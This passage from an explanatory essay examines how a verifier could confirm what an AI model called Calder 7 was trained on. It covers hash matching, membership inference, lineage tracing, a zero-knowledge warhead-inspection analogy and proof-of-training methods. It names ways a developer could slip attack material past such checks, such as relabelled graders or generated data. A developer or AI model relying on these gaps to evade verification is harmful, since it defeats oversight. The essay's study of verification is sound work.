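To look for reused text, the agency could compute a hash of every document its programme used or produced, and the verifier could search for matches in the public training data. This would catch only exact copies, because changing one comma changes the hash. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* also includes a test of whether a particular model wrote a piece of text, which could catch some distillation. The test needs either a great deal of text or several retrained versions of the suspected model, so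 a verifier would probably reserve it for suspicious parts of the data.

Environments and graders leave fewer traces to search for, because a grader may contribute only numbers. The verifier would need to know where each environment and grader came from and include it in the reruns. If the developer obtained a grader from the agency and recorded it under a harmless name, perhaps only someone familiar with the secret programme would recognise it.

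The attestation also doesn't cover how C7-base was made. If the developer had put attack material into the base model before 5 March, or had built C7-base on an earlier secret programme, the answer would still be yes. The verifier would have to trace the lineage back to random starting weights to rule this out.

### Proof without a trusted verifier

Arms-control inspectors have a similar problem. They need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a genuine nuclear warhead, but its owner can't let them see the design. In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed using a zero-knowledge protocol, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

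The inspector fires neutrons through the object at a panel of detectors that count the ones getting through. The raw counts would form a picture of the design, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with a count that cancels the picture out. For instance, where a real warhead would add 3,000 counts, the owner preloads 7,000. A real warhead then brings every detector to about 10,000, and the inspector sees a blank image. If a fake let 3,400 neutrons through at that spot, the detector would read about 10,400. The extra 400 would stand out because random variation is about 100 (the square root of 10,000).

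The owner might try to load the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two supposedly identical sets, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the object and which on a warhead already known to be genuine. An owner who cheats with mismatched sets has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and less than one chance in 1,000 of going undetected for ten rounds.

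In the warhead test, inspectors see the evidence for themselves, whereas everyone except the verifier has to take the verifier's word for the Calder 7 attestation. The test also compares two objects as they are now, while the attestation concerns how a model was made. A direct equivalent of the test could show that two weight files match without revealing them, but that wouldn't be enough to show that the developer kept offensive weights or data out of training.

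Cryptographers are working on ways to prove how a model was trained. The developer commits to the starting weights, the data and the finished weights, then produces a mathematical proof that training on that data turns the starting weights into the finished ones. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or the data. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues did this for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, and proving each training step took about 15 minutes of computing. Frontier models have vastly more weights and train for many more steps, so the method would need to become far more efficient.

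Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a less demanding check in 2023. The developer gives the verifier the training data and a series of checkpoints. A model remembers data unusually well just after training on it, so the verifier can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer says it used. The method caught every known attack on proof-of-learning, but the verifier has to see the data and keep it confidential.

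Both methods can show which data a model was trained on, but not where that data came from. For example, a flawless proof could establish that Calder 7 was trained on a particular file of polite conversations without revealing that the offensive model generated them.
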